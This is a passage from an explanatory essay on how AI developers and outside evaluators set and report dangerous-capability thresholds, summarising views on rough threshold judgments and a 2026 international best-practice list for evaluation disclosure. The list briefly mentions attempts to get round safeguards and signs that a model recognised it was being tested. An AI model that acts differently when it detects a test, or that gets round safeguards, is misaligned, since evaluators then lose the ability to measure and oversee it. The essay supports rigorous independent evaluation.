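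Another reply is that a rough argument can still lead to a good decision. Clymer thinks companies that want to keep risk low may use simplifying approximations if they explain them clearly and have good reasons for them. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's threshold decisions rest largely on overall impressions, but thinks most of them turn out well. Both views seem fair while models are clearly below a danger level. Near the threshold, a few points on a test can change the decision, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the allowances.

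Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving independent auditors the same access as the developer, including the ability to use versions that don't refuse requests and to train the model further. They also want developers to commit in advance to limits well below the level at which they think harm would begin. A developer that sets its limit after seeing the scores can find a reason to make it slightly higher.

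### What evaluators should disclose

An international network of government AI institutes has begun to set common standards for reporting. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* set out what outside evaluators should record, including:

- every change to the instructions or settings, with the reason for it and its effect, including versions they discarded
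- how they divided the questions between tuning and final testing
- the amount of reasoning they allowed and the number of attempts per question
- which company ran the model for them, since some providers run weaker versions of the same model
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- the statistical uncertainty in the results
- any signs in the model's output that it recognised the test

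The network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the rest for the final score. If evaluators tune their instructions on the same questions they use for the final score, that score may overstate how well the model does on new questions. This error is cautious when someone is arguing that a model is weak. Testing a badly configured or weakened copy of the model is more dangerous, because it lowers the score and makes the model look safer.

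These records would let a reader see how hard the evaluators tried, which is the information Stein-Perlman found missing. However, the guidance covers only automated tests of models, not tests of agents, which supply much of the evidence about cyberattacks. It also does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator who followed it could report the 30% in the worked example with its sampling interval and token budget, but she would still have to justify the 10 points, the 8 points and the 60% threshold without its help.
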